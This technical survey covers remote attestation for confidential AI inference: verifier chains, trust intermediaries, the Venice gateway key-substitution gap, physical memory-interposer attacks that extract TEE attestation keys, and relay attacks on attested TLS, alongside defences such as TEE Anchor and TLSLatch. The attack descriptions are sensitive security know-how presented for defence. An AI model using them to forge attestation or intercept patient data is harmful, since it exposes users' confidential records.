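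Kostal and colleagues currently prefer to set the combined status to the lowest status of any component, so a warning about one GPU lowers the status of the whole server. They also keep each component's findings and separate the facts the attester reported from the verifier's conclusions. The result can also identify the policies the verifier applied and include the original evidence. A hospital that receives the evidence can have another verifier repeat the appraisal, but the operator has to reveal more about its machines.

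### One agent that attests the platforms

*Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures* (Jing, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different hierarchy, in which customers attest one program and that program attests the machines. In its example, a medical application sends CT scans to another company's inference service, which stores data with a third company. The application's owner cannot list every machine these services might use, and may not know about the third company.

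The cloud's operator runs an infrastructure agent in a TEE. The agent has a policy for acceptable platforms and a separate module for each chip maker's evidence. The company that runs the summarising service attests this agent, inspects its policy and gets a public key for the whole cluster. It uses the key to encrypt a deployment request, which contains the program's settings and a rule for checking its image.

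A scheduler that nobody has to trust then chooses a machine. A deployment agent in a TEE on that machine sends its evidence to the infrastructure agent. If the evidence meets the policy, the infrastructure agent releases the cluster's private key. The deployment agent decrypts the request with the key, checks the image and starts the program.

The deployment agent also hashes selected parts of the request to form an abstract service identity. Instances with the same software and relevant settings get the same identity, even if they have different processors or amounts of memory. The hospital could attest the infrastructure agent once and then compare each instance's identity with a single expected value.

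The process is recursive because each service checks the services it uses, and its identity covers the rules it uses to check them. The hospital's application might check the identity of a load balancer, which checks the model servers behind it, so the application never needs a list of those servers.

The shared identity reflects only the settings it covers. Jing and colleagues leave out command-line arguments, because the same arguments in a different order would produce a different hash. If the company used a command-line option to quantise the approved weights while loading them, the identity would not change. The company would have to put the number format in a configuration file that the identity covers, and the hospital would have to check that it had.

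The cluster's private key is another weak point. Every approved deployment agent receives it, so an attacker who extracted it from one machine could decrypt other customers' deployment requests. Jing and colleagues exclude physical tampering and side channels from their threat model.

In a test of a prototype on two machines, starting a program took a median of 17.99 milliseconds with attestation and 17.73 without it. Connecting to a service took 63 to 141 microseconds with attestation, compared with 45 to 55 without it, as long as the controller that checks identities had free threads. These figures mostly measure identity lookups. Because the infrastructure agent was unfinished, the figures do not show how long it would take to attest real hardware from several makers.

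SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs, and SPIRE, the software that implements it, already use a similar two-level structure. A SPIRE server checks each machine, for example using a document signed by the cloud provider. An agent on the machine then checks facts about each program, such as its user account or container image, and gives the program a short-lived certificate from the server. All replicas of a service can share one SPIFFE name.

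An administrator assigns that name, whereas the deployment agent in Jing and colleagues' design calculates the identity from the configuration. If the administrator's rule specifies only a user account, the company can replace the serving program and keep the name. SPIRE's agent also normally runs on an operating system that the machine's owner controls, so the hospital would need TEE attestation underneath it for protection from that owner.

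Any system that issues certificates to programs also has to handle programs that change afterwards. At the IETF meeting in 2025, a participant from AMD pointed out that a program can keep presenting the same credential after its security state has changed. A short credential lifetime limits how long this can continue, as it does for attestation results.

### Services that explain what a hash means

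These hierarchies can establish that a server runs a particular program, but the hospital wants to know whether that program stores records. *Proving Attributes about Confidential Compute Services with Validation and Endorsement Services* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara, 2025) proposes a hierarchy of services that check attributes like this and sign endorsements for them.

Each service would specialise. One might calculate the correct measurement for a virtual machine of a given size, and another might trace a program to its source code or check that the developer compiled it with certain protections. A service that checks limits on storage and network access would come closest to answering the hospital's question. It could confirm that the settings block the program from writing to disk, but not that the program handles the records properly in memory.

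The company would register its service's attestation and then ask a suitable validation service for an endorsement. The validation service would look for an existing endorsement in a cache or examine the company's service directly, then store any new endorsement for later users. The hospital could search a registry for services with the attributes it wants. If none had enough endorsements, the registry could request the missing ones.

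The validation services would themselves run in TEEs, and a root service would attest and endorse them. To keep the chain from going on forever, the root's operator would publish the root service's expected measurement and a certificate from its build process that links the program to its source code. The hospital would still have to decide whether to trust the root, much as browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust.

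An endorsement is only as reliable as the test behind it. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara suggest estimating a server's location from the time it takes to answer network pings. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the server within about 1,000 kilometres. A circle of that radius around Frankfurt includes London and Zurich, so the test would not show that the records stay in the European Union. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara call their location endorsement coarse, and they left implementation and evaluation of the whole design to future work.

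## What intermediaries are trusted for, and how to trust them less

Several organisations could make a mistake or lie before the hospital's software accepts a token for one of its 5,000 servers. The table lists what each could do if it were dishonest or controlled by an attacker.

| Intermediary | Could falsify | Could withhold | Could learn | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A certificate for a fake chip that reports any measurement | Revocation notices and security fixes | Which chips are in use, if verifiers query its services | Another maker's evidence about the same component |
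| Cloud host | Little, unless it breaks the hardware protection | Machines and network access | The timing and size of requests | Outages are obvious, but a physical attack may leave no sign in the evidence |
| Attestation service | A pass for a bad server | Results | Each server's hardware and software versions | A second verifier that appraises the same evidence |
| Publisher of reference values | Approval of a harmful build | New values, or the withdrawal of old ones | Who downloads the values | A public log, and people who inspect or rebuild the software |
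| Log operator | Different versions of the log for different readers | Entries | Which entries each reader looks up | Readers who compare their copies |
| Gateway or reseller | Any part of a request outside the encryption | Requests and answers | Who sends requests and when, or the full text if encryption ends at the gateway | A client that checks the server's evidence and key itself |

When an intermediary withholds information, it is usually easy to notice because requests fail. But if a chip maker delays a revocation, or a publisher is slow to withdraw a flawed build, the affected servers keep passing attestation checks, so the delay is harder to notice.

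An intermediary can learn from the evidence it handles without leaving a trace. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker can use evidence to find machines that run weak firmware. An attestation service that appraises many fleets therefore holds information worth stealing, even if it never issues a false result.

A chip maker's power comes from the keys it puts into its chips. If the maker generates a key outside the chip and copies it in, someone who steals a copy can impersonate that chip, even to a verifier that has a list of the fleet's genuine chips. A chip that generates its own key removes this risk, but the factory still has to certify the right public key. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises this process can forge evidence.

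### A compromised lead verifier

In their IETF draft, Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure. An attacker who controls it could approve bad evidence, combine honest partial results wrongly, or leak the evidence it receives. The hospital checks only the lead verifier's signature, so the attacker could sign a token that contains the attacker's own public key. If the attacker could also redirect the hospital's traffic, the hospital would encrypt patients' records to that key. An attacker who controlled only a GPU verifier could do less, because they could falsify only the results about GPUs.

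Any single verifier in a chain can, according to the draft, block or delay the process, drop evidence or insert false partial results, so the chain is only as secure as its least secure verifier.

The draft requires a lead verifier to keep its keys in a secure environment and recommends making its operation auditable. For chains, it requires the parties to specify which verifiers and paths they accept, and recommends that each verifier sign its own results so that others cannot alter them. These signatures help the hospital only if it receives them, and Intel's sample token does not include NVIDIA's signature.

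Deshpande and colleagues assume that an attacker may compromise a verifier but not the keys that sign evidence and results. This is a strong assumption, because someone who controls a verifier may be able to make it sign false results without copying its key.

### Adding parties can raise or lower the risk

Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising each verifier in a given year, and these chances are independent. In a chain of four where any one can cause a false pass, the chance that the attacker controls at least one is

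1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percent.

With ten verifiers it would be 9.6 percent. If a forgery instead needs two independent roots of trust, each with the same 1 percent chance, the attacker has to compromise both:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent.

Which formula applies depends on what each vendor's root of trust attests to, not on the number of vendors. A server with an Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPUs has two roots of trust, but each attests only to its own vendor's chips. An attacker who could forge Intel's evidence could run a harmful program beside genuine GPUs, and one who could forge NVIDIA's could attach a fake GPU to a genuine CPU. Either forgery is enough, so the risk is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent. The hospital's risk is 0.01 percent only if both roots have to attest to the same component.

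### When two roots fail together

The 0.01 percent figure also assumes that nothing can break both roots at once. Let c be the chance of an event that does, and p the chance that each root fails for a reason of its own. The chance that both fail is then

c + (1 − c) × p².

If p is 1 percent and c is 0.1 percent, the result is 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure for independent roots. A third root would lower it only to 0.10 percent. Once it has two roots, the hospital would gain more from reducing the shared risk than from adding vendors.

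Cryptography is one shared risk. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

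Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have all used elliptic-curve signatures for attestation reports. A practical way to forge such signatures could let an attacker fake evidence from all three at once. The two companies' statement does not establish that these signatures are affected, but it makes the assumption that the three makers' evidence is independent harder to defend.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the US government's most sensitive classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to sign software. The NSA's guidance does not describe these methods as broken. An executive order from June 2026 requires organisations to move digital signatures on high-value systems to post-quantum methods by 2031. The NSA also warned that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection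 might need costly replacement. This warning could apply to chips with identity keys burned into them.

Government orders are another shared risk. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen to Apple's privacy guarantees if Google had to comply with a government request that did not bind Apple. An order could also reach several vendors at once, since Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies.

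### Requiring m of n approvals

The hospital could send the same evidence to n verifiers and accept a server only if at least m of them approve it. An attacker would then have to compromise m verifiers to forge a pass. The drawback is that the hospital can't accept any server when fewer than m verifiers are running.

The table assumes that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising each verifier, that each is out of service 1 percent of the time, and that all these events are independent.

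| Approvals required | Chance of a forged pass | Time without an answer each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 88 hours |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 174 hours |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.6 hours |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 260 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 5 minutes |

Requiring approval from two of three verifiers protects better than relying on one verifier against both wrongful approvals and outages. But every server must be appraised three times, and two more organisations learn what the fleet runs. All three verifiers also need current reference values. If one is slow to add the values for a firmware update, the other two must both be running and both approve until it catches up.

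These figures cover only compromised verifiers. Three honest verifiers that trust Intel's root key would all accept a report signed with a key stolen from Intel.

### A second root or an outside appraiser

In the part of Private Cloud Compute that runs on Google Cloud, Apple guards against a compromised hardware root of trust by requiring roots from at least two independent vendors. This requirement applies only to components that could leak user data if compromised. Google's Titan chip protects the host's start-up, while Intel and NVIDIA provide the protected environments for the CPU and GPUs (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

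InfoQ interprets the rule to mean that an attacker who compromises Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone cannot break the verification chain. That would be true only for the components the rule covers, and only if both roots attest to the same facts about them. Apple does not specify in its announcement which roots cover which component. The second root also does not protect against Apple, which approves the software and writes the program on the user's device that checks it.

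Other cloud customers may depend on one company both to provide the machines and to verify them. Google Cloud, for example, runs its own attestation service. TechRadar's *Confidential Computing and the Role of Trust as a Service* argues against this arrangement because confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the infrastructure provider, but a provider that also handles attestation still has to be trusted. According to Google Cloud, customers in regulated industries such as healthcare may require the two roles to be separate.

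Google's Confidential Space lets organisations compute on shared data without revealing it to each other. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers can have Intel's attestation service check the environment before a workload receives its keys. Intel, not Google, then decides whether the environment passes. But on a machine with an Intel processor, Intel both certifies the chip and appraises its evidence, so a failure at Intel could still produce a false pass.

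In a press release, DigiCert (2026) announced that it would act as a neutral root of trust for workloads on Google Cloud. DigiCert is best known for issuing website certificates, and it neither makes the chips nor runs the cloud. The two companies spent a year developing the service, which DigiCert presents as a complement to Google's attestation.

The press release contains no technical details, so it is unclear whether DigiCert appraises the chips' evidence itself or signs findings supplied by Google. If it only signs Google's findings, the hospital would mostly get another signature on Google's assessment rather than a second assessment of the evidence.

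### Letting the client do the checking

The hospital can also appraise the evidence itself instead of using an attestation service. The company sol pbc's journal app, which can send work to a model on confidential hardware in Microsoft's cloud, does this. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how the app checks AMD's signature, a record of what the machine started, and the GPU's evidence before it sends anything. The expected values are part of the open-source app, so the company cannot change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version.

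This removes the attestation service, but users still have to trust AMD, NVIDIA and the company that publishes the values. jer and extro list several gaps. The app does not yet check AMD's list of revoked certificates. Nobody outside the company has audited the design or rebuilt the server software. The company keeps all the keys that sign its public records in one place, so an intruder there could probably sign false records.

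Building the values into the app also makes it slower to withdraw an old server image. In November 2026, sol pbc introduced a new image that fixed two security flaws. The old image stayed in service while users updated their apps, and even an up-to-date app might connect to a server still running the old image.

### Attesting the verifier and logging its results

If the hospital keeps a central verifier, it can have the verifier attest itself first. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a relying party that only stores a verifier's key is assuming that nobody has compromised the verifier since it stored the key. Deshpande and colleagues recommend that verifiers attest each other before they exchange evidence or results.

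These checks would reveal a replaced program, but they would miss a mistake in the approved program or a policy that is too lenient. They also need their own root of trust. A verifier for Intel servers could run on an AMD processor so that a flaw in Intel's chips would not expose the verifier as well, though the verifier would still accept a well-forged Intel report.

A public log of results lets others see false passes. If the hospital accepted only tokens with a receipt from an outside log, a compromised service could not get a false token accepted without leaving a permanent entry. The company that runs the fleet could search the log for tokens naming servers it doesn't own. An auditor could also repeat a random sample of appraisals if somebody had kept the original evidence.

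If the auditor repeated 1 percent of appraisals, it would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all of 300 false passes. But it would miss a single false pass, used to steal one patient's record, 99 percent of the time. The auditor can also find an attack in the log only afterwards, when the hospital may already have sent the record.

Existing public logs mostly cover software. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes a tamper-proof public record of the server software for Google's private AI service, along with results from an independent audit. Users' devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data. That record can help expose a secret build, but a software log does not show whether an attestation service passed a server that was running other software.

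### Gateways and the Venice finding

A gateway passes requests between users and one or more model providers. A reseller may run one so that its customers can reach many models through a single account. Ordinary web encryption protects only one connection at a time, so it ends at the gateway. A proposal submitted to the IETF in June 2026 notes that every such intermediary can read the plain text, and recommends encrypting the content separately, all the way from the client to the final server.

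Even a gateway that only routes requests can be valuable to an attacker, because many gateways store an organisation's access keys for all its AI providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* describes two flaws in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, that could have let anyone with an account take over the gateway. LiteLLM's developers have since fixed both.

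Encryption protects content from an intermediary only if it ends beyond that intermediary. Phala's *e2ee encryption* explains that its system encrypts requests to a key from its gateway's attestation report, but the gateway still has access to the plain text. Phala advises customers to choose its confidential models if they also need evidence about the provider behind the gateway. Lugani and Narjala describe Google tools that keep the prompt encrypted until it reaches the protected environment where the model runs.

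Venice, a service that resells access to models, offers end-to-end encryption for some of them. *TEE 및 E2EE 모델*, part of Venice's Korean documentation, promises a cryptographic guarantee that not even Venice can access the user's data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a gap in this protection that a security researcher known as KTibow found in November 2026.

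The user's software encrypts the prompt to the model server's attested key. According to *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026), the private half of that key exists only inside the protected environment. The answer is encrypted to a different key, which belongs to the user. In Venice's system, this key travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, where Venice's own server handled it. An insider, or someone who had broken into Venice, could have substituted their own key and read the answer. Miller describes this attack as possible but does not report that anyone carried it out.

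The server's attestation would pass throughout, because the server would be running the approved code. The evidence lets the user verify whose key encrypts the prompt, but it doesn't let the server verify that the key used for the answer is the user's. If the user's software put its key inside the encrypted prompt, the gateway could not replace the key without also losing the prompt.

Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's own, had missed the problem. If each review had an independent 50 percent chance of missing it, all four would have missed it only about 6 percent of the time. Either the flaw was harder to find than those odds assume, or the reviews shared a blind spot. One person carried out two of them, which makes a shared blind spot more likely. Repeated reviews, like multiple roots of trust, protect less when they can fail for the same reason.

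Professional reviews are scarce. NEAR AI and Phala, whose technology Venice uses, both build on an open-source system called dstack, and both have suffered break-ins. According to Miller, a 2025 audit of dstack is the only professional audit of the software these services run. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that pays researchers for finding flaws in its software.

### Central services or direct checks

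The best argument for a central attestation service is that appraisal is easy to get wrong. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* summarises an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found 28 issues, eight of them serious, in a system that processes WhatsApp messages with AI. One was that the checking code took the firmware version from the machine's own report instead of from AMD's certificate, and another was that the client sent no nonce. If a company of Meta's size can make these mistakes, a hospital writing its own verifier could make them too. A second argument, from Birkholz and colleagues, is that a signed result lets a relying party trust one verifier instead of keeping track of many manufacturers.

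A central service can also respond faster to a newly discovered flaw. It changes one policy, and if its tokens last five minutes, all 200 hospitals that use the fleet stop accepting the affected servers soon after the servers' next appraisal. If each hospital ran its own verifier and 95 percent updated within a week, ten would still accept those servers at the end of the week. But a bad policy or an outage at the central service would also affect all 200 hospitals at once.

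The hospital can keep much of this speed without giving up the decision. Chip makers already sign their revocation lists, so the hospital's own verifier can accept a list from any source after checking the signature. jer and extro plan to have their service keep a current copy of AMD's list, which the app will verify each time it connects. The service could not forge the list, but it could send an outdated one, which the app would need to reject.

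A hospital whose staff can maintain a well-tested verifier is probably better off running its own, because then no outside service can issue a false pass. A small clinic that would leave its verifier out of date for months is probably safer with a central service, and safer still if it can require approval from two of three services.

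## Tying evidence to a particular machine, owner and connection

Even a hospital that runs its own verifier well can accept valid evidence from the wrong machine. An attestation report shows which software a genuine Intel or AMD chip is running, but not who has physical access to the machine or whether the hospital's encrypted connection ends at that chip. Many designs treated both gaps as minor, on the assumption that even a machine's owner could not extract the hardware's secrets and that the usual ways of tying evidence to a connection were sound. Research from 2025 and 2026 showed that neither assumption is safe.

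### Physical attacks on server memory

A server's main memory is outside the processor, so a TEE has to encrypt what it stores there. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks in which a small device attached to the memory defeats that protection. According to KU Leuven, the device for the first, Battering RAM, costs less than 50 euros, and the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard. The second, TEE.fail, came from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

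According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), Battering RAM and the related Wiretap attack worked only on an older generation of its server processors, which use DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended Wiretap to processors with DDR5 memory, including Xeon 6. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system kernel. This requirement makes TEE.fail harder for an intruder, but a machine's owner already controls the host's operating system.

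Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both attacks to the deterministic memory encryption in current server processors, which always produces the same encrypted text for the same data at the same address. The encryption engine is part of the processor, so a real fix requires new hardware. Intel's older protection for consumer chips varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

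AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also kept its position that such attacks are out of scope. But the Confidential Computing Consortium's stated aim is to make attacks by a machine's owner uneconomic, and the attack equipment costs under $1,000, which is little compared with the value of a hospital's records.

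On Intel machines, these attacks expose the memory that holds the attestation key. An attacker can therefore extract a key from their own server and use it to forge reports that contain the approved measurements, without access to any of the hospital's 5,000 servers. The forged reports will pass until Intel revokes the key. According to SecurityWeek, attackers can also use the extracted keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. The hospital relies on the CPU's evidence to show that approved software checked the GPUs, so a forged CPU report undermines both the CPU and GPU evidence.

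### Evidence from one machine, a connection to another

The other gap is in the network connection. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake. The client creates a temporary secret x and sends the server the public value g^x, and the server creates its own secret y and sends back g^y. Both can then compute the shared secret g^(xy), but an eavesdropper cannot. They use this secret to derive a handshake key, which protects the rest of the handshake, and then an application key, which encrypts the data.

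Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange. Many versions use intra-handshake attestation, where the server sends its evidence during the handshake. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) describes an analysis of seven ways of tying that evidence to the connection. Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet did the analysis with ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They tested whether the evidence was tied to the shared secret, the handshake key and the application key, with each tie giving a stronger guarantee than the one before.

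| What the evidence covers | Tied to the shared secret | Tied to the handshake key | Tied to the application key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce (Meta) | No | No | No |
| A separate attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| The server's public key | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key (Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems) | No | No | No |
| A value that TLS derives early in the handshake, alone or in two combinations | Yes | No | No |
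| The researchers' proposed repair | Yes | Yes | No |

All seven methods allow relay attacks, in which a client accepts evidence from one machine while connected to another. The hospital could receive a genuine report from an approved server and still send a patient's record to an attacker. Even the proposed repair does not tie the evidence to the application key. Sardar thinks doing so may be impossible within the handshake without further assumptions.

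Sardar (2026) explains in slides for an IETF meeting that if the evidence covers only a nonce, an attacker can relay it without stealing anything. If it covers the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, a copy of the official vulnerability entry for Cocos AI, describes the second case in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and rates its severity 7.5 out of 10.

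Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* summarises an earlier analysis that found diversion attacks on Intel's own version of attested TLS and on a draft standard. In a diversion attack, somebody redirects the connection to a different machine that runs identical software. This matters less to the hospital if the other machine is one of the 5,000, since the load balancer may send a record to any of them anyway, but it matters a great deal if the machine is in an attacker's workshop.

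### The vendors' responses and the dispute

Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding in February 2026. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but that a good design should not depend on a single assumption. They plan to adopt the proposed repair and then explore attestation after the handshake. They also cite TEE.fail as a reason to take key theft seriously, so physical attacks make the connection problem worse.

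In July 2026, Edgeless Systems published a security advisory, the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its vulnerable example code, and the draft standard's authors withdrew it. Sardar also lists Meta's private AI service, which processes WhatsApp messages, as vulnerable, but the draft's timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta. Trail of Bits had audited that service without finding the problem. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit used no formal methods.

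Sources disagree about how much the flaw affects. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reflects the more alarming view. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in one way of building a protocol and that the hardware and attestation itself remain sound. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but this narrower reading matches the research, which assumes sound hardware.

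Sardar calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the flaw's severity score is higher than those of several hardware attacks. The scores are a poor basis for that comparison. The effects of TEE.fail may be just as serious, but it has no score because it has no entry in the vulnerability catalogue. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the draft, states that the published flaw does not depend on weak cryptography. It also lists ten more potential vulnerabilities under disclosure, with provisional scores of up to 9.8.

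Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first and giving a secret only to those that pass. The machines then use the secret to set up their connections, so a machine that relays someone else's evidence would lack the secret and could not authenticate. An attacker with an extracted Intel key could still get the secret by forging evidence that passes the first check.

### Establishing who runs the machine

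Until chip makers change their memory encryption, the practical defence against physical attacks is to accept only machines that a trustworthy organisation guards. Sakurai proposes TEE Anchor for this and compares it with several other schemes.

An AMD chip normally signs its attestation report with a key derived from a secret in the chip. A cloud provider can instead install a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, which AMD derives from a seed it keeps for that provider. The key's certificate identifies the provider, so a report from a server the provider doesn't run would lack the right certificate. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as reserving these keys for cloud providers, so a hospital that owned its machines probably could not get one.

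With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner collects a unique identifier from each machine and signs a certificate that contains it. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in Intel's certificate for the machine. Sakurai expects that any organisation will be able to issue these endorsements, but they work only with Intel's TEEs.

Rezabek and colleagues proposed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) in 2025. It relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores keys and signs measurements separately from the TEE. The TEE's report authenticates the signing key of a virtual TPM on the host, and the cloud provider certifies that this TPM belongs to it. Some versions add evidence from a physical TPM. The verifier can then link the protected virtual machine to the provider's equipment, but must also trust the TPM, and TPMs have had their own security flaws.

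The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared registry of chips and their physical locations. Several independent organisations manage the registry, which is signed and append-only, like Apple's ledger of Google Cloud hardware. Before a machine joins, members may have to witness it in person, attach tamper-evident radio tags or collect DCEA evidence, and a majority of members must approve the entry. This is a lot of work for 5,000 servers, but the hospital would not have to rely on the operator's claims about where they are.

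### How TEE Anchor matches certificates

TEE Anchor uses ordinary certificates, like those that identify websites, to record which organisation manages which chip. When a machine arrives, an administrator checks the maker's signature on Intel's certificate or AMD's report, then reads the chip's permanent identifier from it. The organisation puts the identifier and the type of TEE into a new certificate, signs it with a key under its own root, and publishes it.

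A verifier then takes the following steps:

1. It carries out normal attestation and stops if that fails.
2. It reads the chip's identifier from the verified report or the chip maker's certificates.
3. It checks the organisation's certificate against the organisation's root, and can also check whether the organisation has revoked it.
4. It compares the identifier in that certificate with the one from step 2.
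5. It confirms that the type of TEE matches.

Suppose an attacker runs a genuine Intel server at home and presents a certificate copied from the hospital's provider. Both documents are valid, but they contain different identifiers, so step 4 fails. It still fails if the attacker has extracted the home server's attestation key, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the home server's chip. To get past step 4, the attacker would need a key from one of the 5,000 enrolled machines, whereas previously a key from any suitable Intel server would have been enough.

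Sakurai uses the chip's identifier instead of its attestation key because the key changes with every update to the trusted firmware, and the organisation would have to reissue all its certificates each time. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker.

In Sakurai's tests on Intel TDX, the extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds to a normal verification time of roughly 14 milliseconds, an increase of 36 percent. On SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, it added 5.5 milliseconds, an increase of only 4.5 percent because the normal check already included a call to Microsoft's remote verifier. For the hospital's fleet, the extra check on TDX would take 5,000 × 5.2 milliseconds = 26 seconds of processor time per round. Issuing a certificate takes 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds, so most of the work of enrolment is making sure that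 the machines are where they should be.

Sakurai contrasts these times with about 300 milliseconds for a signed statement from a virtual TPM in DCEA and 550 milliseconds for one from a physical TPM. The gap would matter if the hospital checked a server at every connection, but much less if it checked hourly, since Schambach and colleagues needed more than a second to attest one server.

### What the hospital still has to trust

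Each scheme keeps the chip maker as a trusted party and adds at least one organisation that vouches for the machine.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What else the hospital relies on | Supported TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | The cloud provider, through AMD | AMD's key service | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel's attestation software | Intel SGX and TDX |
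| DCEA | The cloud provider | The TPM and its keys | TEEs that can be linked to a TPM |
| Proof of Cloud | A majority of the alliance's members | The shared registry and the methods for witnessing machines | Those with chip identifiers |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the hospital accepts | The organisation's certificate key | Intel, AMD and, so far only in emulation, Arm |

TEE Anchor adds the fewest new components, but its guarantee depends on the organisation's physical security and staff. A certificate cannot show that a machine is still in the guarded building, so a stolen server would pass until the organisation revoked its certificate. Sakurai also excludes supply-chain attacks. If somebody extracted a chip's keys before delivery, the organisation could enrol a compromised machine, so Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's stored information on arrival.

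These schemes offer the least protection when the organisation that vouches for the machine is also the attacker. A dishonest operator could enrol its servers correctly and then attach the memory device. Tom's Hardware reported that researchers at ETH Zurich had disclosed a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's attestation reports with software alone. A hospital that distrusts its operator would therefore do better to accept certificates only from an outside organisation that inspects the machines, or to use a registry such as Proof of Cloud.

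Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor can also reduce relay and diversion attacks on TLS, since a key in a guarded machine is safe from physical theft. This holds only if the key can't leak in any other way, and Sardar's slides mention two: a bug in the server's code, and someone outside the TEE supplying the key while the service is running. So the evidence still needs to be tied to the connection, even when the machine's owner is known.

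### Attesting after the handshake

If the server sends its evidence during the handshake, the application key doesn't exist yet. Sardar therefore favours post-handshake attestation, where the server sends the evidence once both sides have the key. The evidence can then cover a value derived from that key, so a relayed report would not match the client's connection. Long-lived connections need to be attested again periodically anyway, so Sardar considers also attesting during the handshake an unnecessary complication.

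Sardar, who co-wrote the leading proposal for this method, believes it can reach the strongest of the three guarantees, but according to the abstract of the 2026 talk, its formal analysis is still in progress. Miladinovic and colleagues also warn that the first application data could travel before attestation finishes. The hospital's software would have to hold back the patient's record until the check succeeded.

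Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe TLSLatch, which enforces that wait without changing the application or its TLS software. It ties the evidence to the server's temporary public value g^y. A program inside the confidential virtual machine watches for this value as the server sends it, confirms that it belongs to a live local connection, and requests a report containing

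hash(server role, type of key exchange, g^y).

On the client's computer, another program lets the opening message through and holds back everything that follows. It computes the same hash from the value the client received. If the report is valid and the hashes match, the program releases the waiting data and stops intervening. Otherwise it drops the data.

An attacker who has stolen the private key for the service's website certificate can impersonate the service, but any temporary value the attacker creates will fail the hash check. If the attacker forwards the genuine server's value instead, the check passes, but only the genuine server can decrypt the record. In several older designs, one long-lived key both identified the service and received its data, so stealing that key defeated both protections.

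Gu, Chen and colleagues give a written security argument for TLSLatch, which assumes that the virtual machine's kernel, TLS software and observing program work correctly and that temporary secrets stay inside the TEE. TLSLatch is not among the seven methods that Sardar analysed, and it covers g^y rather than the shared secret, so Sardar's results do not settle whether it is safe. The argument covers only full handshakes, so clients have to switch off two common TLS shortcuts, resuming an earlier session and sending data in the first message.

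The tests used a server with a processor from Hygon, a Chinese chip maker, and clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 57 to 66 percent less time than an open-source gateway that wraps one encrypted connection in another. For 64 MB requests, it took 44 to 82 percent less time than the method in Alibaba's confidential model service, which encrypts the data a second time. A faster batch mode checks many connections together afterwards, but it would not suit the hospital because a record might reach the wrong machine before the check caught the problem.

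TLSLatch cannot detect a physical attack on the attested machine, and TEE Anchor does not by itself tie the evidence to a session, so the hospital would need a check of each kind. If it encrypts every record directly to a key in the server's evidence, it avoids the nonce-only relay. The server should still replace that key often so that a stolen one exposes fewer records.

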